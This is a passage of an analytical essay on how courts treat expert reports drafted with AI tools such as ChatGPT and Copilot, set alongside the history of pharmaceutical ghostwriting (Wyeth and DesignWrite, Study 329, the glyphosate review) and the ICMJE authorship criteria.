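In *In re Celsius Network* (2023), the bankruptcy of a cryptocurrency lender, an expert submitted an early example of a report written by AI rather than by its signer. According to the ruling, as quoted by Drug and Device Law Blog, AI generated the 172 pages within 72 hours at the expert's instruction. He testified that a comprehensive report by human authors would have taken over 1,000 hours. He had not reviewed the material behind any of the sources the report cited and did not know what his team had done to review it. The report repeated paragraphs and contained factual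 mistakes. The judge found that no standards had controlled how the AI operated and excluded the report under Rule 702.

The findings quoted in the blog suggest that the judge excluded the report because nobody could show that its method was reliable, and not, as the blog describes it, because a machine wrote it. He noted who had written the report to explain why he was evaluating it separately. By the same reasoning, if an expert had signed 172 pages from junior staff without looking at their sources or knowing how they had worked, that report should have been excluded too. *Celsius* is therefore a case about method and ownership, and it offers little guidance on an expert who has AI write a report and then checks each source.

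In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and estates, heard a dispute over the management of a trust. An expert for the party challenging the trustee had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check his damages calculation. On the stand, he could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, say which sources it had drawn on, or explain how it worked. The judge tried the calculation on Copilot and got three different answers, none matching the expert's. When the judge asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it recommended that experts verify them first.

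The judge took that reply to mean that Copilot's developers recognise the need for human supervision. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot generates descriptions of itself the same way it generates its other answers. Copilot's varying answers were a better reason for doubt. The judge rejected the expert's figures and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it. He also said such evidence should go through a Frye hearing, where a court asks whether specialists generally accept the method behind it.

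Accounts of *Weber* disagree about how much the chatbot mattered. Drug and Device Law Blog describes the expert as parroting numbers that Copilot had generated. Dyer and colleagues and Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* say that he used it only to check his own. According to Greenberg Traurig, the judge found the valuation unreliable and speculative, and raised the use of AI as a further concern. The expert had not, for instance, testified about fund fees or taxes. If that account is right, he might well have lost even without using Copilot. But using it did make him less able to answer for his method, because it added a step that he could not describe under questioning.

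### A conclusion fixed in advance

On 24 January 2020, gas from a failed hose exploded at the Watson Grinding and Manufacturing plant in Houston, killing three people and wrecking nearby homes. Victims sued 3M, which serviced the plant's gas detectors. 3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer, to say whether its technician's work had met the standard of care. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) gives his fee as $90,000 for a 30-page report, at $475 an hour.

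*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Autenrieth's ChatGPT prompts from court documents. He asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending the company's standard of care, and added that it should "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding".

*AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026), an opinion article that draws on the logs, reports that he typed this on 10 June and had a draft seventeen minutes later. The draft opened with a neutral statement that he had been asked to evaluate whether 3M met the standard. It said legal fault was a matter for the court, then concluded that 3M bore "0% technical causative responsibility". Plagiarism Today reports that in another exchange he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

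The prompts became known because one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed that a five-page document called a "citation overlay" looked AI-generated. Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT logs, and he returned with 350 pages of them.

The share of the report that ChatGPT wrote is less certain than the prompts. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the plaintiffs put it at more than 80 per cent and accused Autenrieth of designing the report to favour 3M. Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* presents 85 to 90 per cent as established, without saying who established it. It also reports that Autenrieth maintained he was qualified to give the report but admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had created most of it, which does not support any particular percentage.

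The percentage also matters less than it sounds. Matching sentences in the logs and the report can show who composed the words, but US courts have cared much more about who supplied the opinion. The prompts are more damaging to him on that question, though he still has a possible defence. An engineer who had already studied the detectors and honestly concluded that 3M was blameless could have typed the same instruction, much as experts have asked lawyers to write up their views.

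But when the expert asked the model to "show how" a conclusion is true, he was asking for reasons, and the model supplied them. An expert who has finished an investigation should be able to give those reasons himself. His question about the pictures suggests he may have needed help even to identify some of the equipment, unless he was only checking a detail.

This case is unusual among the five levels of drafting help because the expert who signed the report chose the conclusion and had ChatGPT write the argument for it. He also chose the best possible conclusion for his client. Much of the harm therefore comes from his loss of independence, which could happen just as easily with a human ghostwriter. ChatGPT produced the argument quickly and left a written record of what he had asked for.

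3M tried to have its own expert disqualified. The plaintiffs then called him to testify so that the jury would hear how he had used AI. In the other cases the opposing party wanted the evidence excluded, but here exclusion would have helped 3M, which had paid for it.

In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to the law firm Arnold & Itkin's press release *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. Nobody knows how much the prompts contributed to the verdict. Two similar decisions also found 3M partly responsible, and Plagiarism Today reports that 3M plans to appeal those too.

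### Evidence admitted despite AI use

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (April 2025), a federal court in New York let an expert testify although he had consulted ChatGPT. Mark Lehnert, the plaintiff's expert, had proposed a safer way to attach the head of a maul, a heavy tool for splitting logs, to its handle. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Intellectual Property Expert’s Opinion as to a Safer Design*, the defendant objected that Lehnert had no engineering degree, had experience designing power tools but not manual ones, and had relied on no technical articles. The defendant also objected that he had asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle.

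Lehnert testified that he put the question to ChatGPT only after finishing his report, and was "quite amazed" to find that it agreed with him. The judge accepted this. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that he saw "little risk" that the chatbot had impaired Lehnert's judgment, since the opinion came from decades of practical experience. He also saw no sign that Lehnert had used ChatGPT to generate a report with false authorities. (Lehnert had cited no articles, so there were none to invent.)

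*Ferlito* permits only a limited use of AI, since ChatGPT contributed nothing to the text of the report. The judge also seems to have had only Lehnert's word for the order of events. Comparing the case with *Weber* is more useful. Both experts said they had used a chatbot to check work they had already done. Lehnert could explain how he had reached his opinion without mentioning ChatGPT, but the expert in *Weber* had given the court figures that were already doubtful and could not explain how the chatbot had checked them.

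A month after *Ferlito*, the judge in *Concord* struck only one paragraph of the expert's declaration, even though AI had introduced an error. Judges have not treated AI use alone as grounds for disqualifying an expert.

### Would a judge exclude a report with no errors?

*Kohls* is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The plaintiffs argued that both professors' declarations were conclusory and lacked any method. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota admitted West's. Provinzino explained that judges apply the rules of evidence less strictly when deciding on a preliminary injunction, and that experts may educate a court on general principles. Hancock had written about much the same subject for the same side, but the court excluded his declaration because of its false citations.

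The judge would quite possibly have admitted Hancock's declaration, which GPT-4o had helped to write, if he had filled in his placeholders by hand. She said she did not fault him for using AI for research. The plaintiffs' lawyers had also argued that ChatGPT is not an expert and that the declaration was not written by a qualified expert. She did not decide that question, but she accepted that Hancock was qualified.

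Still, judges look at more than errors. Provinzino warned against experts who "abdicate their independent judgment" in favour of ready-made answers. The judge in *Concord* quoted that warning but did not think it applied, because a person had found the article, and so she was more lenient. In *Celsius*, the expert's ignorance of his own sources was among the main grounds for exclusion. Judges seem to regard borrowed reasoning as a serious fault, but a false citation lets them reject a report more quickly.

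Drug and Device Law Blog argues that *Kohls* reached the right result for the wrong reason, because the real problem with an AI-generated report is that the opinion no longer belongs to the person who signs it. An expert may not simply repeat another expert's opinion, so the blog argues that she should not be allowed to repeat a program's. It concludes that courts should not admit such reports unless someone can validate how the model works, which it considers impossible for most large language models.

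The first half of this is persuasive, but the second half requires too much in some cases. If the valve engineer can test every step of a model's argument against the broken stem, she does not need to know how the model produced the argument. She needs that kind of validation only when she relies on an output she cannot check herself.

Suppose she uploads her photographs and signs ChatGPT's explanation of the fracture without testing it. She checks only that every cited study exists and supports the sentence that cites it. The report then has no false citations, but none of its reasoning is hers. A judge who learned how she made it would have plenty of grounds to exclude it. Federal courts have rejected experts who merely agreed with a lawyer's draft. In *Shoraka v. Bank of America* (2023), which did not involve AI, a federal court in California excluded a report that consisted almost entirely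 of paragraphs copied from websites.

Courts have also rejected experts who relied on other kinds of software without understanding it. In a 2022 case over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a federal judge in Maryland refused testimony from an expert who had fed data into a set of algorithms and, in effect, clicked "Go". In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), as Dyer and colleagues describe it, a damages expert could not explain how a commercial tool called Derwent scored the importance of patents. He understood a second tool, IPLytics, but had given its input factors equal weight without a rationale. A federal court in Delaware excluded his testimony.

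A judge might never learn how the engineer made her report. In *Kohls* and *Concord*, the opponents found false references. The experts in *Khoury* and *Weber* revealed their use of AI under questioning, and in the Watson Grinding case a suspicious document led the lawyers to the logs. The engineer's report has no false references, so an opponent would have to think to ask her how she made it, and she would have to answer honestly. She could also study the report beforehand and explain it fluently. Because reports like hers can go undetected, we can't tell from the decided cases how many experts have signed one.

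Her prompts would settle the question, but lawyers are still disputing whether opponents may see them, notably in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*. Swift expects experts to become more careful about what they type. They could, for example, ask a model for five ways to frame the case and pick the one that suits the client, leaving no record of what they wanted.

Experts will most likely learn from these rulings to check their references, which may make such reports harder to catch. Provinzino's plea was to "verify AI-generated content in legal submissions!" This is sound advice, because experts who follow it will mislead courts less often about what has been published. But an expert can check every reference in a report without thinking about its argument, and her opponents then won't have the kind of false citations that exposed Hancock.

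## What did the lawsuits over medical ghostwriting reveal?

Medical journals published ghostwritten articles for years without their readers noticing. In the cases that reached court, the unnamed writer usually worked for a firm that a drug company had hired. The article appeared under the name of a guest author, an academic who had not done the work that authorship requires. The practice came to light because patients sued the companies and the patients' lawyers obtained the files. Those files show that the company had often decided on the article's message before the academic saw a draft.

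### Hormone therapy and DesignWrite

The fullest record comes from lawsuits over Prempro, a hormone pill for women after menopause that combines oestrogen and a progestin. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued its maker, Wyeth, over breast cancers that developed while they were taking it. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, Fugh-Berman (2010) used them to reconstruct how Wyeth worked with DesignWrite, a medical communications firm. She had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, so she was not neutral, but she cites individual documents that anyone can look up.

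An article typically went through these steps:

1. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings on publication strategy, where staff discussed messages, outlines and possible authors.
2. DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth.
3. DesignWrite worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft.
4. It sent this company-approved draft to the academic who was to be the author.
5. It worked the academic's comments, if there were any, into a third draft.
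6. It helped to submit the paper to a journal and to answer the reviewers.

DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review article in 1997, when Wyeth assigned it 20 of them, and later charged $25,000. By 2003 the firm counted more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing the articles, but they gained publications, which count towards promotion and prestige. McHenry complains in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (2010) that this practice also puts colleagues who write their own papers at a disadvantage.

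Wyeth wanted reviews and commentaries because it could not legally advertise a drug for unapproved uses, but the law did not treat journal articles as advertising. Large trials had not shown that hormones prevent dementia, for example. One slide show in the files advised using reviews to "disseminate messages that fill the gaps not addressed by current studies". The articles that followed suggested benefits against Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, failing eyesight and wrinkles.

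The documents let readers compare the company's plans with the published articles. Notes from a planning meeting in 2000 name a proposed author for a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. DesignWrite's writer then received a list of points to include, among them why progestins "may not be responsible". The article, published in 2003, stated that laboratory studies had given no "physiologic foundation to implicate progestin". By then the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, had reported more breast cancers among women who took the combined hormones.

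Many of these sentences would have survived a fact-check. A ghostwritten review from 1998 concluded that the data "fail to provide definitive evidence" that hormone therapy raises the risk of breast cancer. No large randomised trial in healthy women had reported results by then, so the sentence was defensible. Readers could have seen the bias only by comparing the articles, which repeatedly expressed doubts about harm but rarely about benefit.

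Sometimes the company also tried to influence which results a paper reported. In 2003, a DesignWrite employee told a Wyeth physician that the marketing team wanted metabolic results left out of the main paper on a new hormone combination, because including them would make the paper "unusable for promotional purposes".

### How much did the academics do?

Some invited authors signed the drafts they received, while others demanded changes. DesignWrite invited Sandra Leiblum to co-author a review on sexuality after menopause. She was puzzled by the arrangement and asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor'". Karen Mittleman, who supervised the firm's writers, had told her that "we become your postdocs!" and promised her complete editorial control. Leiblum then complained that the outline contained many factual errors and put too much weight on hormones compared with relationships. She agreed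 to be an author only after DesignWrite had incorporated her many changes.

Leiblum's case weakens any claim that every signer simply approved the draft they were given. Still, the published article said that the changes caused by oestrogen loss "may contribute to lower self-esteem", and Fugh-Berman lists it among the articles that carried Wyeth's message. Leiblum may well have believed this, but someone else had chosen the subject and the starting point, and even a critical reviewer mostly responds to what is already in the draft.

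Wyeth and DesignWrite allowed changes that did not alter a paper's message. When one author asked to shorten a paper on bone loss, participants in a planning meeting agreed, provided that the paper still presented hormones as the most cost-effective way to prevent bone loss. Another author tried unsuccessfully to name the ghostwriter as a co-author.

The bluntest document is a 1999 e-mail in which Gerald Burr of Wyeth answered a question about reusing papers the company had already commissioned. "You can't just put another name on the article," he wrote, "but you can plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college." He advised discarding the first author's changes and giving the new authors Mittleman's original draft, because Wyeth owned that draft but not the published version.

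Readers did receive some disclosure. In October 2001 a journal mailed 128,000 physicians a supplement on hormones and breast health that came out of a meeting organised by Wyeth and DesignWrite. Wyeth spent $413,140.60 on the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation for doctors' continuing education. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and stated that the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had drafted the articles from the speakers' slides for $25,000 each. Doctors therefore knew who had paid, but were falsely assured that the authors had decided what the articles would argue.

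Fugh-Berman concludes that such articles "almost certainly" contributed to millions of women taking hormones without a medical need. This inference is plausible, since Wyeth's planners expected the articles to influence prescribing. But the documents do not show how many prescriptions any article caused, and doctors also heard from sales representatives and colleagues.

### Was Wyeth unusual?

*Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* (Stern and Lemmens, 2011) cites, among other evidence, a 2008 study of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) by Joseph Ross and three colleagues. They reviewed court documents, mostly dated 1996 to 2004, from lawsuits against the drug's maker, Merck, and found about 250 that concerned authorship. For clinical trials, Merck's staff prepared manuscripts, alone or with a publishing company, and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author.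 For reviews, marketing staff planned the article and paid a company to write it, and the recruited academic was commonly the only named author and was offered a fee.

Ross and his colleagues also checked 96 published articles on the drug for disclosures. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support. Only 36 of the 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. These counts measure disclosure and do not mean that all 96 articles were ghostwritten.

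During a lawsuit, David Healy and Dinah Cattell obtained a status report that a New York agency, Current Medical Directions, had prepared for Pfizer in January 1999. It covered 85 articles on Pfizer's antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft). Some already had a first draft while the authors' names were still "to be determined". The editorial *Increasing the trust in scientific authorship* (2003) describes how Healy and Cattell compared these with other articles on treatment with the drug, which researchers can rarely do. The comparison covered 55 of the agency's articles that they found in print and 41 others from 1998.

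| | Agency's articles | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per article | 6.6 | 2.95 |
| Pages per article | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Earlier and other publications listed per academic author | 70 | 37 |
| Citations per article published in 1998 | 20.2 | 3.7 |

The agency's articles reported 25 clinical trials, all with results favourable to Pfizer. Of the other 41 articles, 18 were positive about sertraline, 20 negative and 3 ambiguous. Only two of the agency's 55 articles acknowledged help from a writer who was not an author.

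Sixteen of the 41 other articles were letters, which are short and which few people cite, so the comparison exaggerates the agency's lead in citations. Without the letters, the citation figure for that group rises to 7.7, still well under half of the agency's. Letters also tend to report side effects in single patients, so one would expect them to be less favourable even if nobody had interfered with the agency's articles. Healy and Cattell did not prove that a ghostwriter wrote each of the agency's 55 articles. They treated the articles as a group because the academics who signed them probably could not share the raw data. Their study is good evidence that an agency could place favourable articles in good journals, under well-known names, and get them cited.

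Surveys provide broader but weaker evidence than the lawsuits. Their usual term for guest authors is "honorary authors". *Transgression in scientific communication* summarises a survey of articles published in 1996, of which 19% had honorary authors and 11% had ghost authors. *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar and colleagues, 2011) repeated the survey with articles published in 2008 in six leading journals. Honorary authorship had barely changed, at 17.6%, while ghost authorship had fallen to 7.9%.

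Neither figure measures how often companies ghostwrite papers, because a ghost author in these surveys can be anyone who contributed substantially and went unnamed, such as a statistician or a junior researcher. The surveys also rely on authors' own answers, and a guest author who is hiding a company's writer has good reason not to report it. In the social sciences, where few drug companies are involved, *And the credit goes to …* found at least one ghost author on about 3% of some 1,880 papers and at least one honorary author on about 43%. Naming undeserving authors is evidently common in academia, while secretly writing papers for commercial clients is much rarer, or at least much less often admitted.

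### Study 329

Study 329 is better evidence about false results than about who wrote them, though it is often cited as the classic ghostwriting scandal. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored the trial, which compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with an older drug, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. The report, published in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* with 22 authors, concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective at ages 12 to 18.

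New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for suppressing and misreporting trial data. In 2012 the US Department of Justice alleged that GSK had helped prepare, publish and distribute a misleading article about the trial as part of promoting Paxil for children, a use the FDA had never approved. GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle this and other civil and criminal charges.

Independent researchers then reanalysed the trial from the company's data and published the result in 2015. On a standard depression scale, patients' scores had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo, differences that could be due to chance. For 34% of the participants, the researchers also checked the original forms that doctors had filled in. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they reclassified events they judged the first team had mislabelled, such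 as suicidal behaviour recorded as unstable mood. They found an increase in serious harms with paroxetine, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

Whether a ghostwriter wrote the 2001 paper remains in dispute. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the authors deny it. Jon Jureidini, a long-standing critic of the paper, argued in 2008 that at least 10 of its 22 authors had made no substantial contribution. The reanalysis used the patients' records to show that the paper's conclusion was wrong, and that finding does not depend on who wrote the paper.

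The journal took no public step until 30 September 2025, when it attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers during an inquiry. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times. Three weeks earlier George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, had sued the publisher, Elsevier, and the academy that owns the journal, to force a retraction. A judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed the suit in March 2026, while the journal's own review was still open. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026), Murgatroyd had relied on a consumer protection law, and the judge did not accept that a journal article is a consumer good.

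### The glyphosate review

A journal did retract an article about glyphosate, partly because of doubts about who had written it. The article, by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, was a long safety review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, published in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in 2000. The review concluded that neither glyphosate nor its main breakdown product caused any harm except eye irritation.

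In 2017 lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancers obtained internal e-mails about the review. California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe* mentions one from February 2015, in which a Monsanto employee discussing the cost of a new paper suggested that the company could save money by doing the writing itself and having outside scientists edit and sign. He recalled that it had handled the 2000 review this way. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review. One offhand e-mail written fifteen years later doesn't establish who drafted which page, but it is hard to see why an employee would invent the precedent.

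The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Nestle (2026) lists grounds that include possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto to the authors, and uncertainty about which parts Monsanto's employees had written and how far the company had shaped the conclusions. In its retraction notice, the journal also faulted the review for basing its conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and leaving out other long-term studies. These are reasons to doubt the review's independence and completeness, but not a finding that glyphosate is dangerous. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, mostly toxicologists, have called for the journal to reverse its decision.

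A review article contains little new data. Readers use this one because they trust the three people named on it to have weighed everybody else's data, and if Monsanto did the weighing, little is left to rely on. Someone who treats a signature purely as evidence may still find the retraction excessive, since later research has presumably confirmed or overtaken most of what the review reported. *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency took roughly this position. The agency told The New Lede that it reviews more than 6,000 studies in reaching its conclusions and that its next assessment will not rely on the retracted article.

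The delay also undermined the promise that authors will answer for their work. The journal said it had received no response to its findings. Kroes and Munro had died, and reporters could not reach Williams. The researchers who requested the retraction in July 2025 told the Science Media Centre, for *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, that they were the first to ask, eight years after the e-mails became public. They said a second review of glyphosate, from 2013, which they also consider ghostwritten, had not been retracted.

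### Could a guest author be liable?

Stern and Lemmens, two law professors at the University of Toronto, proposed in 2011 that readers should sue guest authors for fraud. They had noticed that universities, journals and medical licensing bodies rarely punished anyone. They found no public sanctions by universities, perhaps because department heads who put their names on their juniors' papers were reluctant to raise the subject.

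Their argument is based on a form in which many medical journals require each author to confirm that they meet the ICMJE's criteria for authorship. A guest author who signs it makes a false statement to obtain a valuable publication, and this leads the journal to print an article it would otherwise have refused. Readers are also harmed, because they paid for articles by real authors. The claim does not depend on whether the article is accurate.

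Stern and Lemmens turned to RICO to make such suits worth bringing. This US law against organised crime also lets private parties claim three times their losses. It requires at least two related offences within ten years, and sending a false authorship form by post or e-mail can count as one. An academic who signs two ghostwritten articles about the same drug could therefore meet this requirement. If a subscription costs $100 and the journal prints 100 articles, each subscriber loses about $1 per fraudulent article. Tripled, that is $3 per subscriber, which adds up to a substantial sum across all subscribers.

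The reasoning is ingenious, but a court would have several reasons to hesitate. Fraud requires that the signer knew the statement was false, and the criteria accept an author who revised the draft "critically for important intellectual content". Leiblum could claim with some justification that she did this. An academic who made a few comments might sincerely believe they had too, especially in a department where everybody signs on that basis. The loss is also artificial, because many readers use a subscription that their university or hospital pays for, and those who read a free article have paid nothing. Murgatroyd sued a publisher under a different law, but the suit's failure suggests that judges will not readily treat a bad article as a defective purchase.

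Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry argue instead, in *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (2012), that authors, including guest authors, could be liable to injured patients whose doctors relied directly or indirectly on an article with false safety data. (Esfandiari worked at a law firm.) These patients have real losses, but they must show that the article was false, that it influenced their prescription, and that the drug caused the injury. The editors of *PLoS Medicine*, which had published the Toronto proposal, thought the new remedies worth serious consideration, but gave *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011) the subtitle "New Perspectives but Few Solutions in Sight".

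No court appears to have held a guest author liable for signing a ghostwritten medical article. GSK paid a settlement over Study 329, but the study's academic authors did not. A similar case was *Hazel-Atlas Glass v. Hartford-Empire* (1944), which Stern and Lemmens believe is the only ghostwriting case the US Supreme Court has decided. Hartford's staff wrote an article praising the company's glass-moulding method and persuaded a union president, William Clarke, to sign it. Hartford used the article to obtain a patent and then to win an appeal against a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. Hazel-Atlas's lawyers suspected that Clarke had not written the article and interviewed him, but he would not admit it. Files showing who wrote it came out nine years later in a separate case.

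The Supreme Court threw out the old judgment because it had been obtained by fraud on the court. When Hartford insisted that the article's claims were true, the justices answered that "truth needs no disguise" and that the article should have appeared openly as a brief for Hartford. Hartford lost its patent, and the lawyers who had used the article lost the right to practise before the Patent Office. Stern and Lemmens argue that courts could apply the same doctrine to a drug company whose lawyers cite articles that the company secretly wrote. This seems the more practical half of their proposal, because it punishes the party that gained from the deception and does not require a judge to put a dollar value on what readers lost.

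### The case for medical writers

None of this makes it wrong for a professional to write a doctor's paper. Stern and Lemmens are much less worried when a research group controls its data and analysis and hires a writer to produce the draft. In that case, they think reporting what the writer did is enough.

Healy and Cattell criticized the industry's methods but also saw advantages in agency writing. Busy clinicians often fail to write up their trials. An agency makes it more likely that at least some of the results will be published, and the writing is probably better. They thought some agencies might take journals' disclosure rules more seriously than many academics do, and cited evidence that company trials report side effects more fully than government-funded ones. Patients gain little from a rule that leaves a finished trial unpublished because its investigators write slowly.

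The defence depends on an honest and specific acknowledgement. Fugh-Berman calls "editorial assistance" a euphemism for ghostwriting. The phrase could describe someone who corrected punctuation, or someone who received the conclusions from a marketing department and found evidence for them. A reader deciding how far to trust the paper needs to know which of these the assistant did, who paid for the work, and who had final say over the text.

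The acknowledged writer, who drafts from the signer's notes and results, is at the third level on the scale of drafting help. DesignWrite often worked at the fourth and fifth levels, supplying the reasons, the sources and, on Wyeth's behalf, the conclusion.

### What carries over to AI

DesignWrite had a client, Wyeth, whose sales depended on what the articles concluded. A language model earns nothing if doctors prescribe more hormones. If a physician has studied the trials, formed an opinion and asked a model to write it up, no company like Wyeth is using the article to increase its sales. The article may contain errors, and she may have checked it badly, but she has not deceived readers about whose interests it serves.

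AI drafting resembles medical ghostwriting much more closely when the person giving the instructions has an interest in the conclusion. In the Watson Grinding case, 3M's expert asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was not at fault. The prompts read rather like a planning note from Wyeth, in which the conclusion comes first and the writer has to find the support. A model that follows instructions well is useful for this purpose because it has no opinion of its own about the drug or the explosion. The drafter's lack of an interest is therefore poor reassurance to readers, who need to know the interests of whoever chose the message.

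A statement that the author used AI would not show readers who had a financial interest in the paper. Suppose a drug company's employee asks a model for a review that casts doubt on a side effect, and an academic edits and signs it. "The authors used a language model to improve readability" could be true and would hide the company's role as effectively as "unrestricted educational grant" hid DesignWrite's. An academic with shares in the company could produce a similar review alone, and the same statement would not reveal the shares. Rules about conflicts of interest already cover the financial interests in both examples, and they would do more good here than a rule about AI use.

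The human cases also suggest that such an article would probably have real references and cautious sentences, and that its slant would come from what it left out. If Wyeth's review articles could satisfy journal reviewers, a competent model's could too.

The biggest difference with AI drafting is the chance of discovery. Medical ghostwriting involved a company, a writing firm and an academic, who had to send each other drafts, invoices and complaints. Lawyers could read these, compare the planned messages with the published ones, and question people such as Mittleman. An AI model makes most of that correspondence unnecessary, because one person can set the message, produce the draft and sign it in an afternoon without anyone else knowing. If the chat log survives, it is better evidence than anything in Wyeth's files, since it records the instruction and the resulting text together. But it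 may be the only evidence, and the person with the most reason to delete it usually controls the account.

Even the records of earlier ghostwriting came out slowly, and only where many people had been hurt or a lot of money was at stake. The e-mails about the glyphosate review were released seventeen years after the review itself. Most research papers involve no injured plaintiffs and no company worth suing, so no court will ever order anyone to produce any prompts used to draft them.

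At $25,000 a review, a company had to choose its subjects, and only large companies could afford a programme like Wyeth's. A model can draft a review for very little money, so a small supplement maker, a campaign group or a single ambitious researcher could now use the same method. A respected author's name is now harder to obtain than the draft. That gives journals some hope, because they can still ask the named author what he or she did.

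A model may also pass on the bias of an old hidden interest without anyone intending it. Models learn from published text, and Study 329 remains in the literature with its 451 citations, as do many of the articles that DesignWrite drafted. Models will have been trained on the criticism too, and a good one may well mention the reanalysis if asked about paroxetine in teenagers. But a doctor who asks for a paragraph on the benefits of hormones for the skin could receive a sentence whose slant Wyeth paid for twenty years ago. Neither the doctor nor the model's developer would have any reason to suspect the slant, and no prompt or e-mail would show where it came from.

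## Can someone who did not write the text be its author?

A researcher can be the author of a medical paper without writing any of it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets the rules that allow this, and *Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing* notes that thousands of journals base their own guidelines on them. The same rules exclude both ChatGPT and a guest author who merely lent a name to a DesignWrite draft. They are much less clear about a researcher who signs a paper that ChatGPT wrote.

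### The four criteria

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

- Contribution: a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
- Drafting or review: drafting the work, or "reviewing it critically for important intellectual content".
- Approval: final approval of the version that the journal will publish.
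- Accountability: agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation and an answer.

Someone who meets fewer than four of the authorship criteria belongs in the acknowledgments. Helping with the writing, raising the money or supervising the department does not by itself make a person an author. A team may not use the criteria to exclude a colleague, so anyone who made a substantial contribution must get the chance to review and approve the draft.

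The committee added the accountability criterion in August 2013. ICMJE (2013) explained that some authors, when asked about possible misconduct, had said that they took no part in that part of the study and told the questioner to "ask someone else". Under the new criterion, an author accepts that "any problem related to that paper is, by definition ...". The committee did not expect every author to be able to do every part of the work. A clinician who designed a trial and cared for its patients may leave the statistics to a statistician, but must have good reason to trust the statistician and must help to resolve any questions about the analysis.

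### Authors who write nothing

Someone who did not write the first draft can meet the drafting criterion by reviewing it critically. Until 2023, the alternative to drafting was "revising" the work critically. The European Medical Writers Association's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* reports that the committee changed the word to "reviewing" because some authors thought they had to alter a manuscript to qualify, even if they agreed with it. An author who could have changed the draft but finds nothing wrong after reading it critically now meets the criterion. The committee published its first guidance on AI in the same update, but changed the word for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

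Without this "or", it would be hard to give credit for large-scale research. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination with more than 15,000 co-authors. If every author had to write some of the text, thousands of people who collected and interpreted the data would lose their credit.

Hurshman and colleagues use this practice to defend AI drafting by comparing two invented professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft and revises it in response to Smith's criticism. Smith then checks the argument and the references before adding her name as senior author. Jones does the same with a language model instead of a postdoc, signs alone and discloses how she used the model. Smith meets the ICMJE criteria, and Jones contributed just as much, so Jones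 must be an author too. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to tighten the criteria, and many senior researchers would then no longer qualify as authors.

The weak point is the claim that the two cases match. If a reader asks why Smith's paper draws a certain distinction, Charlie, its other named author, can explain, but only Jones can answer such a question about her paper. Hurshman and colleagues recognise this and accept that Jones may have to vouch for every part of the paper, including the parts the model produced. If she does, they add, her contribution may be more authorial than Smith's. This seems right, but it makes their conclusion conditional, because Jones, unlike Smith, may have to be able to defend every paragraph to count as an author. The ICMJE criteria don't reflect this difference, because they apply to each person separately and don't cover whether the named authors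 can between them explain the whole text.

### Listing what each person did

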